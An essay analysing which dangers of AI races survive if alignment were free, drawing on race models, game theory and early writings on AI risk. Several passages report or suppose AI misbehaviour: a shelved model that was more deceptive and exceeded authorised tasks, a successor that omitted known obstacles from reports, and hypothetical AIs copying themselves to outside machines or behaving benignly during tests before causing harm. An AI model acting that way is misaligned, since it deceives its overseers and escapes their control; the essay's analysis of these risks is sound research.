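# Harms of AI races that remain when alignment is free

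## What would it mean for alignment to be free?

An AI race is a competition in which developers or states speed up their work on artificial intelligence mainly to be ahead of rivals. The developers are companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and the states, in most accounts, are the United States and China. The usual goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches capable humans in nearly all cognitive work. Calls to win such a race have official backing. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) cite a congressional commission that in 2024 advised the US Congress to fund a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, and a US government plan with "Winning the Race" in its title. They doubt that a race to AGI is already under way, but argue that one would harm even its likely winner.

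The most familiar objection to racing is that a developer in a hurry may skip some of the work needed to align an AI system, that is, to make it do what those in charge of it intend. Researchers call the burden of this work the alignment tax. *Alignment Tax*, by markovial, defines it as what developers give up by building an aligned system instead of an unaligned one, including time, computing power, performance and money. It describes two extremes. With "No Tax", an aligned system performs as well as an unaligned one, so nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned version. With "Max Tax", alignment destroys all of the system's performance, so developers must choose between an unaligned system and no benefit from AI at all. markovial expects the actual tax to fall between the two.

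Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, distinguishes two ways of dealing with the alignment tax, as markovial reports. Companies and governments can be willing to pay it, which means holding a system back until it is aligned. Or researchers can reduce it, by advancing kinds of algorithms that are easier to align or by making existing algorithms easier to align, until developers are willing to pay what is left. A race makes both harder, because a rival that refuses to pay may get ahead and research to reduce the tax takes time. Alignment is free when the second approach reduces the tax to zero, so that developers' willingness to pay no longer matters.

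Alignment is not free for any developer today. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Internal tests showed that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor and tended to go beyond authorised tasks without checking back (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). "For anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off," said Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the model gave up less easily on difficult tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that persistence against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. Only weeks earlier, OpenAI had presented the predecessor as its most aligned model in *GPT-6 Astra*.

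Scrapping the earlier version also delayed OpenAI. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, nearly two months later, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Other work on the model presumably filled some of those weeks, so the delay is at most a rough measure of the tax. Even after the delay, the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, according to an OpenAI summary that thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

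### The supposition

Free alignment here means that every developer obtains AI systems that do what those in charge of them intend, without spending extra time or money or losing capability, and uses only these systems. This is a stronger assumption than a zero alignment tax, under which a developer could still neglect alignment out of carelessness or keep a free method secret from everyone else. It also covers every generation of systems, so it excludes the scenario Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn about, in which the first AGI behaves as intended but catastrophic misalignment appears later in more powerful successors.

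Christiano defines an aligned system as one that *tries* to do what its operator wants, though it may misunderstand an instruction. The definition used here is stricter because it also requires the system to understand its instructions, but it doesn't require the ability to carry them out. It removes more harms than Christiano's definition, so any harm that remains under it also remains under his.

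The definition is undemanding because it only requires a system to be aligned with the intentions of those in charge, whether or not those intentions are good. A tyrant's system can therefore be perfectly aligned. Some writers instead use "aligned" for a system that pursues what is good for humanity. If alignment in that sense were free, most dangers of racing would disappear by definition, because such a system would refuse to serve a tyrant.

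It also remains open who is in charge of the model. A commercial model has a developer, who sets limits, and users, who give it tasks, and the two may want different things. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2, it tightened the default limits on requests for help with cybersecurity, and it accepts that this makes the models less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for permitted security work, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). A model that turns down a hacker under such limits is obeying its developer. Safety makes the model less useful here, but this loss is not an alignment tax, because the limits protect against misuse by users and OpenAI would still need them if alignment were free. Anyone can download, run and change the trained parameters of an open-weight model, so in practice whoever runs it is in charge.

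Finally, AI systems that each obey their owners can still cause harm together. Two states whose weapons follow orders exactly can still destroy each other. If a thousand funds each instruct a trading system to sell when prices fall, the systems can follow those instructions faithfully and cause a crash that none of the funds wanted.

### Which harms survive

A harm survives free alignment if no step in its causal chain requires an AI to act against those in charge of it.

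An AI system told to manage a data centre might disobey its operators by copying itself to outside machines and taking over their computing power. This harm depends on disobedience, so free alignment would remove it. A ruler might order AI systems to identify political opponents, read their messages and direct the police to their homes. This harm would remain, because the systems are following orders at every step. Alignment makes it worse, because the ruler no longer depends on officials who might hesitate.

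The word "requires" matters because many harms can come about in more than one way. A war might start because a military system fired against orders, or because a government ordered it to fire. Free alignment prevents only the first, so war remains possible, though it may become less likely. The test separates harms that remain possible from those that don't, without estimating their probability.

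We can apply the idea of free alignment to the five catastrophic risks from advanced AI that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list. They call a risk catastrophic only if it could kill at least 100 million people, in one event or several linked ones, or do harm of similar moral weight. Some of the five depend on a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals.

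| Risk | How it comes about | Must an AI defy those in charge? | Does it depend on a decisive strategic advantage? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover by misaligned AGI | Systems with goals at odds with human values seek power and disempower humanity | Yes | Not on a human actor's; the AI itself must be able to overpower people |
| Catastrophic misuse of aligned AGI | A group or individual in control of AGI uses it to dominate the world | No | Yes |
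| Preventive war | A state attacks in order to stop a rival from obtaining AGI | No | Only on the belief in one |
| Accumulative catastrophe | Successive disruptions weaken social systems until they collapse | No | No |
| Gradual takeover by aligned AGI | Competition leads people to hand more and more power to AI | No | No |

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that if developers understood alignment and built it into all frontier systems, this would by itself eliminate only the danger of takeover by misaligned AGI. They grant that people who could rely on aligned AGI might use it to counter the other four dangers, but argue that none of the four depends on an AI being misaligned.

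The survival test supports them, with a qualification about accumulative catastrophe. Some of the disruptions that add up to a collapse could happen because systems fail to do what their operators want, and free alignment would remove those. The remaining risk is smaller and comes from disruptions caused by systems that work as intended. Their entry on misuse is narrower than it needs to be, because a small group could use an obedient system to help it make a biological weapon without first dominating the world. That harm also survives free alignment.

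### Are the risks independent?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also claim that the five hypotheses rest on substantively different assumptions, so rejecting one gives little reason to reject the rest. Much of their case against racing depends on this. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the four surviving risks has a 5% chance of occurring. The chance that at least one occurs is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%, if they are independent, but only 5% if either all four occur or none do.

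They acknowledge that all five risks rest on the assumption that large increases in AI capability are likely. They accept it because the people who favour racing do too. That is fair in an argument with those people, but a reader who doubts rapid progress can discount all five.

Misuse and preventive war are more closely linked, because both entries involve a decisive strategic advantage. Later in the same paper, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether the winner of a race would get one. The leader might need to be many steps of capability ahead of its rivals, and the rivals could steal its models or sabotage its data centres. If this is right, world domination by whoever controls AGI becomes much less likely. The risk of preventive war falls less, because a government will act on what it believes about its rival's lead, and it may be wrong. If the argument convinced governments, though,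 it would reduce both risks.

Accumulative catastrophe and gradual takeover also seem to share a cause, since both become more likely when AI spreads through a society faster than its institutions can adjust. The four risks therefore look more like two loosely linked pairs than four separate dangers. In the extreme case, where both risks in a pair occur or neither does, the invented figures give a total risk of about 10%, which is about half the total if all four were independent and twice the figure for any one risk.

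There may also be a link in the other direction. In a footnote, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that learning that a takeover by misaligned AGI is unrealistic may raise the probability of catastrophic misuse. This makes sense because a would-be dictator has little use for a system that ignores orders. So we can't find the danger that remains when alignment is free by subtracting the part due to misalignment from an estimate of total AI risk, because the other risks may grow when alignment is free.

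### Accident, misuse and structure

AI risks are often sorted into accidents, where systems cause harm by behaving in unintended ways, and misuse, where people deliberately cause harm with systems that work as they intend. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argued that this division draws attention to the last step before the harm, the malicious user or the faulty system, when the causal chain is often much longer. They added structural risk, which is harm that arises from the incentives and situation of many actors and requires neither a malfunction nor a malicious user.

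Zwetsloot and Dafoe use the European railway system before the First World War to illustrate how a technology can contribute to harm without malfunctioning or being misused. On one prominent interpretation, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise either quickly and completely or not at all, which helped turn a crisis full of defensive decisions into a general war. Historians still debate how much the railways mattered. Zwetsloot and Dafoe note that AI could similarly lead to war by making states fear for the safety of their nuclear weapons, even if no autonomous system took part in the fighting.

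On their account, structural risk differs from misuse and accidents in what would have to change to prevent the harm. Preventing misuse means changing a malicious person's motives or access, and preventing an accident means changing an engineer's competence or caution. A structural risk would stay about as high if any one actor behaved differently. They compare it to an avalanche, where asking why the slope became so steep can be more useful than asking what set the snow moving.

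*Clarifications about structural risk from AI* acknowledges that the structural category overlaps with accident and misuse, and that defining it by how much structure matters would leave its boundaries vague. Negligence is also hard to classify. In the discussion under *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, one commenter placed unintended disasters caused by negligence somewhere between accident and misuse. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that "accident" can carry plenty of blame when a company deploys a product, as it did for Boeing with the 737 MAX, whereas "structural" suggests that no particular person or organisation was at fault.

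The division only partly shows which harms remain when alignment is free. Free alignment removes accidents in which a system departs from what its operators intend, but it doesn't remove misuse. Three of the five catastrophic risks (preventive war, accumulative catastrophe and gradual takeover) are mainly structural, and they also remain. But a harm can have structural causes and still depend on imperfect alignment. Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. The car detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the collision, but engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look worse than competitors' cars. They were also under pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit. These pressures were structural, but they led to harm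 because the engineers faced a trade-off between safety and performance, which free alignment would remove. If the brake had acted exactly when the engineers wanted it to, they would have had no reason to switch it off.

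## What do models of AI races predict when safety costs nothing?

The engineers who switched off the Uber car's brake traded safety for performance. Most formal models of AI races centre on the same trade-off, in which a developer can improve its chance of winning by taking fewer precautions. Assuming that precautions don't reduce that chance shows how much of the predicted danger comes from the trade-off.

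### The 2013 model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first AI. Each team has a capability c, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and µ. It chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, builds its AI first. Any increase in safety therefore lowers a team's score by the same amount, which is the model's version of the alignment tax.

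Only the winning team's precautions affect the risk of disaster. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, where e measures enmity between teams. At e = 0 the teams don't care whose AI succeeds, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster.

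The authors look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own. In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Suppose every team chooses the same s, so each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth se more to it than letting a rival win, because s × 1 − s × (1 − e) = se. Its gain is therefore εse/µ. But the team might have won anyway, with probability 1/n, and it has now made a disaster more likely in that case, at a cost of ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when

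s = µ/(en).

This holds when µ is below en. Otherwise every team chooses s = 1.

With five teams, e = 1 and µ = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.2, so the race has an 80% chance of ending in disaster. Each team has a one-in-five chance of winning and, if it wins, a one-in-five chance of avoiding disaster, so its expected utility is 0.04. If they all chose total safety, each would expect 0.2, but any one of them could then gain by taking fewer precautions. More teams or more enmity make the equilibrium more dangerous. Information about capabilities also makes it more dangerous. In this example, the chance of disaster rises to about 83%, whether teams know only their own capabilities or everyone's.

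### Removing the tax

Armstrong and colleagues do not consider a race without the tax, so the following derivation extends their model and is not one of their results. Let the score be c − ts, where t is the tax and t = 1 gives the original model. Ranking teams by c − ts gives the same order as ranking them by c/t − s. Lowering the tax therefore has the same effect as raising µ to µ/t, and equilibrium safety becomes µ/(ten), up to a maximum of 1. For five teams with e = 1 and µ = 1, the results are:

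| Tax (t) | Safety each team chooses | Probability of disaster | Expected utility of each team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.08 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |

When the tax is zero, the score is c alone. Precautions no longer affect a team's chance of winning, but they still make its AI safer if it wins, so every team chooses s = 1 and the risk of disaster falls to zero. In this example, a tax of 0.2 is already low enough to produce that result.

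Each team's expected utility is still far below the full value of 1. A team wins with probability 1/n and otherwise gets 1 − e, so its expected utility is 1 − e(n − 1)/n, which is 0.2 here. The 0.8 shortfall is due to the chance that a rival wins.

Removing the tax also strengthens the motive to win. With the full tax, winning is worth only se = 0.2 more to a team than letting a rival win, because the rival's AI would probably cause a disaster anyway. Without the tax, the difference is e = 1, five times as much. This has no effect in the model, because a team's capability is fixed and it can improve its chances only by cutting precautions. A real developer could respond by hiring more people, buying more chips or releasing systems sooner.

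The model doesn't include time, so a two-year race and a twenty-year race have the same result. It also leaves out war, because teams can't attack each other. It counts only the teams' utilities, so it ignores harm to anyone else, and a victory has the same value whatever the winner does with its AI. The zero in the table therefore applies only to disasters that the winner's own precautions can prevent. The paper gives little detail about these disasters, though it opens with the worry that powerful AIs could be dangerous if not carefully controlled.

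Later models in the same tradition lead to the same result when safety is free. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, add luck, so the state with the best score is more likely to win but not certain to. They find that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead makes victory much more likely. But safety still reduces a state's score in their model, and if it didn't, neither state would have a reason to neglect it. They mention that a state may attack a rival whose technology threatens to shift the balance of power, but they set this risk aside to study the dangers of developing and using the technology itself.

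Free alignment also removes one argument for slowing down. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models competitors who divide their spending between safety and performance. According to *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a summary of the paper, raising the price of computing power is likely to improve safety if safety needs a growing share of that power as systems become more capable. If safety needs no computing power, a higher price only slows everyone down, and any benefit must come from something other than better alignment.

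Experimental evidence suggests that people respond to the trade-off between speed and safety. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a race game in which a company advances 1 step per round by working safely and 1.5 steps by working unsafely. Each unsafe choice adds to the risk that the company loses everything it has earned. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants in an idealised race were more likely to choose the unsafe option when they were behind. If safe work were as fast and as well paid as unsafe work, a company that was behind would gain nothing by working unsafely. The experiment supports the claim that competition erodes precautions that put a company at a disadvantage, but it can't show how people would race without that disadvantage.

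### Safety that alignment does not provide

In other models the disaster is broader. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022), a preliminary draft, models two states racing to deploy a technology such as an AI weapon. Each state learns more about the technology over time. In every period it can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build or, once it knows enough, deploy a weaker version it understands better. The powerful version is more likely to win the race but also more likely to cause a disaster. The winner gets 0, the loser gets −e, where e is again enmity, and a disaster gives both states −1.

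Their examples of disaster include an unintended nuclear war and terrorists obtaining a weapon of mass destruction. AI weapons could cause such harm by malfunctioning, by spreading to other people or by changing states' incentives to start or escalate a conflict. Criminals might steal an AI cyberweapon that works perfectly. A state might develop a system that can find its rival's nuclear weapons, and in a crisis the rival might fire them for fear of losing them. Neither harm requires misalignment. Some malfunctions would also remain with aligned AI, because an obedient system that analyses intelligence data can still wrongly conclude that an attack is coming.

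In this model, free alignment would make deployment less risky without making it safe, and a partial improvement can backfire. When a powerful version of the technology becomes safer, states that would have waited or used a weaker version may deploy it, which Stafford and colleagues call risk compensation. According to the published abstract of *Safety Not Guaranteed*, this effect weakens or reverses the benefit of safety improvements when rivals are not yet deploying the riskiest technologies.

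The draft illustrates the effect with a race in which enmity is low (e = 0.3) and one state is ahead. If a state's most powerful version has less than about a 17% chance of causing a disaster when deployed, both states always deploy. Between about 17% and 20%, there is an equilibrium in which the state that is behind waits. Above about 20%, there is an equilibrium in which both wait, and if the state that is behind catches up, they deploy only the weaker version.

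Suppose deploying the most powerful version carries a 25% risk, with misalignment accounting for 10 of those percentage points. Free alignment lowers the risk to 15%, and both states now deploy immediately. Stafford and colleagues don't calculate this case, but with their other parameter values, the chance that the race ends in disaster rises from about 4% to about 16%. The result is the same if the weaker version's risk stays at 5%, as in the draft, or falls in the same proportion.

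The outcome depends on how much risk is left. If free alignment reduced the risk of deployment to 2%, both states would still deploy immediately, but the chance of disaster would be only about 2%. The outcome also depends on enmity, because bitter rivals may already be deploying their most powerful versions, in which case any improvement in safety reduces the danger. The example assumes that the states settle on the safest available equilibrium. If they were already deploying recklessly at a 25% risk, free alignment would help.

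The *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*, an interactive tool from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), can be used to examine a similar case. Suppose a breakthrough lets developers align many AI systems, though not all, with relatively little loss of performance. Would the systems they build be safer? *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* concludes that technical safety research may not be enough by itself, and that people also have to think strategically about how to deploy and govern it.

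### When developers choose their speed

In two models from late 2026, developers choose how fast to advance. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models laboratories advancing from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In an illustrative scenario, three racing laboratories get there in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If they instead follow a common rule that maximises their joint payoff, they take 69 months and the chance is about 4%. Each racing laboratory goes fast because it wants the prize for arriving first, bears only part of the danger it adds, and prefers to receive its payoff sooner.

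Gan interprets the catastrophe as the result of misalignment, so free alignment sets its probability to zero. Neither racing laboratories nor those under the common rule then have a reason to slow down, because each month of delay in the scenario still reduces the payoff by 0.25% but no longer improves safety. Everyone would go as fast as possible, and the 51-month gap between them would disappear. The model implies this result, though Gan does not work out the case. The result depends on which gains and losses the model includes, and Gan notes that the common rule is not a social optimum because it ignores consumers' gains and any losses outside the laboratories' own stakes.

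*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms and a safety threshold that rises at a fixed rate. If the leading firm's capability exceeds the threshold, there is a risk of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. When the risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium. When it is intermediate, the firms may either race or pace themselves, and when it is high, pacing is the only equilibrium.

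If the risk is zero, the firms race forever. They have no reason to regret it, because the model assumes that equal advances raise both firms' profits. But the threshold can represent institutional preparedness as well as alignment research. If alignment is free but institutions are unprepared, a disaster remains possible, and the firms may still pace themselves so institutions can catch up. Fudenberg and Koh find that faster safety progress favours pacing, whereas a lower risk at a given distance above the threshold favours racing. How free alignment affects the firms' behaviour therefore depends on which of these it changes.

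### How free alignment can start a race

A small game with invented payoffs shows how removing a danger can lead states to race when they would otherwise hold back. Two states each choose whether to race or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 3. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 2. Whenever at least one races, a disaster happens with probability p, and both get −2 instead.

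A state that races alone therefore expects 4(1 − p) − 2p, or 4 − 6p. If both race, each expects 2 − 4p.

| What happens | p = 0.3 | p = 0.1 | p = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| A state races alone | 2.2 | 3.4 | 4 |
| Both race | 0.8 | 1.6 | 2 |
| A state is left behind | −0.6 | −0.2 | 0 |

At p = 0.3, mutual restraint is stable. A state that expects its rival to hold back gets 3 by holding back too and 2.2 by racing. When p falls below 1/6, racing alone is worth more than 3. Racing is then the better choice whatever the rival does, so both states race.

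Suppose p starts at 0.3 and all of the danger comes from misalignment, so free alignment reduces p to zero. If the states were holding back, removing the danger makes them race, and each state's payoff falls from 3 to 2. If they were already racing, each state's payoff rises from 0.8 to 2.

Now suppose that misalignment accounts for 0.2 of the risk and war for the other 0.1. While both dangers exist, the states can hold back and avoid both. If alignment is free, only the risk of war remains, and 0.1 is too small to deter them. They race and face a 10% chance of a disaster that restraint had prevented. If war accounted for 0.2 instead, mutual restraint would remain stable even with free alignment.

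*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that a catastrophe that would strike every competitor doesn't deter racing, however large it is, because it cancels out of each competitor's decision. In the small game, this is true only for a state that expects its rival to race. The disaster is then equally likely whether or not the state joins the race, so racing is always better. A state that expects its rival to hold back would create the danger by racing. Free alignment can therefore start a race between states that trust each other to hold back, but it can't worsen the incentives of states that were certain to race anyway.

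### Which payoffs are realistic?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use the same kind of game to argue against racing. They start with the payoffs they attribute to supporters of racing, which make the game a prisoner's dilemma. Both sides would prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race, but each does better by racing whatever the other does. They then change two of the payoffs, one at a time, and warn that only the order of the payoffs matters.

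*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) describes a race to artificial superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds human performance in nearly all cognitive tasks, as a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races. The last column gives the paper's payoffs. These treat the first number in each cell of the paper's table as the column player's, because the opposite order would contradict the paper's text.

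| What happens | Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum: the case for racing | After adding the risks of a race | After doubting a decisive advantage | Katzke and Futerman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| One races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One is left behind | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first change makes a race more harmful but gives neither side a reason to avoid it, because racing is still better whether the rival races (1 rather than 0) or holds back (4 rather than 3). The second change makes racing alone no better than mutual restraint. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. This is true if a dominant strategy must always be better. But with these payoffs racing is still never worse, and it is better if the rival races, so a state with any doubt about its rival's restraint should race.

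Their case would be stronger if they subtracted the risks when one side races alone, not only when both race, because a lone racer can also misuse its AI or provoke a preventive war. If these risks made racing alone worth even slightly less than 3, a state that trusted its rival would have a definite reason to hold back. The small game above subtracts such risks from the payoff for racing alone, which is why restraint is stable in it when p is high.

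Most of their reasons for the second change still hold if alignment is free, since rivals could still steal the leader's models or attack its data centres. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also consider an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in capability caused by AI systems doing AI research, which could give one side a large lead. They reply partly that such an explosion would increase the risk of losing control to AI. Free alignment weakens this reply, so racing while the other side holds back might again be worth more than mutual restraint, which would bring back the prisoner's dilemma.

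Katzke and Futerman base their payoffs on the dangers of war, loss of control and concentrated power. Free alignment removes only the loss of control that comes from misalignment. They claim that a "non-negligible probability" of any of the three is enough to make both the United States and China prefer not to develop superintelligence. This is too strong, because the danger has to outweigh what a state would gain by winning. In the small game, a 10% chance of disaster is not negligible, yet each state still prefers to race alone.

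One of their examples shows how free alignment could strengthen the incentive to develop superintelligence. In it, the United States thinks that it has a 10% chance of losing control if it develops superintelligence, and that China has a 20% chance of developing it if the United States does not. It considers losing control and Chinese dominance equally bad, so it develops superintelligence to reduce the chance of such an outcome from 20% to 10%. If alignment were free, development would reduce that chance to zero. Obedient Chinese systems would still give China a decisive military advantage, so the risk from not developing superintelligence would remain at 20%.

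Free alignment could also make an agreement harder to keep. Katzke and Futerman argue that verification doesn't have to be perfect, because a race is so dangerous that a state will hold back even if it is not quite sure its rival will. In the small game, a state needs to be about 64% confident of its rival's restraint when p is 0.3, about 89% confident when p is 0.2, and certain when p is 1/6. Inspections that reassure states enough while they fear AI might therefore be inadequate once alignment is free.

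The main objection to these results is that they depend on invented payoffs. The small game makes mutual racing worth 2 and mutual restraint worth 3 even when p is zero, without specifying what the racers lose. They might waste resources or leave themselves too little time to adapt, but this has to be shown. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe one argument for racing, which is that aligned AGI, used well, could cure diseases and greatly increase economic growth, so it would be better to have it sooner. If these benefits made mutual racing worth 4, both states would race when alignment is free, and they would be better off than under mutual restraint. The competitors in Gan's model and in Fudenberg and Koh's also do best by going fast once the catastrophe is removed.

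The game also models only one disaster. If the harms that remain when alignment is free are large enough, and the states expect to suffer from them, p stays above 1/6 and restraint remains stable. But harm to other people doesn't affect the states' choices unless they care about it, so self-interested rivals will race however large the danger is if it threatens only bystanders. Fudenberg and Koh make the same point about firms, which would find it easier to slow down if they took account of losses to society.

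## How much of the early worry about AI races was about misalignment?

The disaster in the 2013 race model disappears once precautions no longer slow teams down. Free alignment would therefore remove the worries of the first people to write about AI races if they feared only that disaster, but only some of their worries if they also feared tyranny or war. Their writing from about 2006 to 2019 shows what they feared, but how much of it was misalignment depends on whether we go by how often they mention it, how much weight they give it, or what they put into their formal models.

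These measures can differ widely even within a single text. In 2011 Shulman and Armstrong, who later built the 2013 model with Nick Bostrom, posted an extended abstract on races towards an intelligence explosion. They highlight two possible consequences of advanced AI, a disruptive change in international power relations and an inadvertent disaster, and discuss each at length. They think the disaster deserves special attention because it could cause human extinction. The model they announce for the full paper covers only accidental catastrophe. Misalignment is thus about half of the harms they mention, gets more than half of the emphasis, and is the only harm in the model.

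The accident Shulman and Armstrong have in mind is misalignment. They argue that AI systems with very different goals could all find it useful to gather resources and defend themselves against attack. A system might therefore seem benevolent during safety tests, while it is weak, but cause great harm once it is powerful. They think developers could very probably avoid this with plenty of time and a careful, centralised effort, but developers in a race might not have that time.

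Their worry about power, by contrast, does not depend on the system being misaligned. A state with sole access to advanced AI might disarm its nuclear-armed rivals and make its position permanent, and they mention permanent totalitarianism as one possible result.

### Which harms the authors named

Most other writers on races to advanced AI also mentioned dangers besides misalignment. An undated wiki entry on LessWrong, a discussion site, warns of "accidental unfriendly AI" and adds that the winner of a race might become a badly behaved human singleton, a single power with no rival to restrain it. Tomasik (2013), in *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race*, expected governments to take control of AI development eventually. He thought they might botch it because they didn't understand the risks, or might use AI and robots for totalitarian purposes. He expected international conflict to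 make both outcomes worse.

Tomasik also worried about whose values an AI would serve. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, had proposed an AI guided by what people would want if they were more enlightened. Tomasik thought this was less likely to succeed in a cold war, because Americans might object to including the values of their Chinese enemies. Aligning an AI with the intentions of such Americans would cause it to leave the Chinese out.

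Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, list corner-cutting on safety and governance and a higher risk of conflict as dangers of an AI race. They worry about the rhetoric of a race as well as an actual race.

*Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom 2017) separates misalignment from other harms most clearly. It distinguishes the "control problem" of designing AI systems that do what their designers intend from the "political problem" of ensuring that the people and institutions empowered by such systems use them for the common good. Free alignment solves the control problem but not the political problem.

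Some authors connected races only with safety. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) sets out the aims of the Singularity Institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It mentions races once, in a list of research worth funding, which includes ways to avoid an arms race that might be won by whoever is most willing to sacrifice safety for speed.

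Shulman's *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (2009) is harder to classify. He describes the concern that machines designing their own successors would leave people no time to deliberate about the process or supervise it. Some authors wanted regulation to slow progress and allow more time to make intelligent machines "safe and broadly beneficial". Others replied that competition between jurisdictions would defeat any such attempt. Supervision matters less if the machines are certain to obey, but people would still need time to decide what to ask of them.

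| Author | Year | Harms connected with a race | Which comes first | What remains if alignment is free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shulman | 2009 | Too little time to deliberate or supervise | No ranking | Too little time to deliberate |
| Yudkowsky and colleagues | 2010 | Victory for the least careful competitor | Misalignment, the only one named | Nothing they connect with a race |
| Shulman and Armstrong | 2011 | Accidental disaster, disruption of international power, totalitarianism | Accidental disaster, because it could cause extinction | Disruption of power, totalitarianism |
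| Armstrong and colleagues | 2013 | An unspecified AI disaster; for each team, a rival's success | The disaster, the only danger they calculate | A rival's success |
| Tomasik | 2013 | Botched AI, totalitarian use, AI as a weapon, exclusion of rivals' values | No ranking | All except botched AI |
| Bostrom | 2017 | Less chance to pause or to accept slower but safer AI; less global coordination | Less chance to pause or accept slower AI | Less global coordination |
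| Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh | 2018 | Corner-cutting on safety and governance, conflict | No ranking | Poor governance, conflict |
| LessWrong | Undated | Accidental unfriendly AI, a badly behaved human winner | Unfriendly AI, but only in order of mention | A badly behaved human winner |

Safety is a concern in all eight texts. Five of them (Shulman and Armstrong, Tomasik, Bostrom, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, and LessWrong) also clearly name a harm that would remain even if alignment were free. None ranks any other harm above misalignment.

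### Why misalignment came first

Shulman and Armstrong rank AI as a more severe danger than nuclear war or engineered pandemics. They argue that a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic that killed billions would still probably leave survivors who could rebuild civilisation, whereas AI systems that killed billions probably would not. Extinction would also prevent future generations from existing, and the AI systems that outlived humanity might lack features that give life moral value, such as love, play and happiness.

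Shulman and Armstrong don't estimate how likely either danger is, and they accept that the harm from a national monopoly on AI could also be permanent, so their ranking could easily be reversed. If extinction destroys all the value of the future and permanent totalitarianism destroys 90% of it, totalitarianism has the greater expected loss once it is more than about 1.1 times as likely as extinction. If totalitarianism destroys only half of that value, it has to be more than twice as likely. Someone could therefore agree with them about the value of future generations and still worry more about concentrated power than about extinction.

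They also treat the danger of *developing* AI as a critical difference from nuclear weapons. Manhattan Project scientists considered whether a test might ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone, but their informal calculations suggested this was extremely improbable. The main danger was what governments would do with the bomb. A misaligned AI could cause a catastrophe even if no government used it against an enemy. Free alignment removes most of this difference between AI and nuclear weapons.

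Misalignment is also the danger that racing most clearly increases. A single project with no competitors could still give its owners lasting power over everyone else, perhaps more easily than a race would, but it could spend as long as it needed on precautions against misalignment. People writing about races therefore had more reason to stress misalignment than people writing about advanced AI in general.

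Bostrom asks what would happen if developers published their research and code, which he expects would bring more of them close to the frontier at the same time. If a rival is close behind, a developer that needs six months to make a finished system safe can't spend that time without risking its lead. It also can't easily accept a safe system that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. Close competition therefore makes the control problem harder, but free alignment removes both effects because safety no longer requires a delay or a slower system.

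Close competition has mixed effects on the political problem. A small group is less likely to monopolise the benefits of AI, which Bostrom counts in favour of competition, but a singleton is also less likely. He uses "singleton" more broadly than LessWrong does, to mean any world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. A singleton could be democratic, and it could solve problems of global coordination that many independent powers could not.

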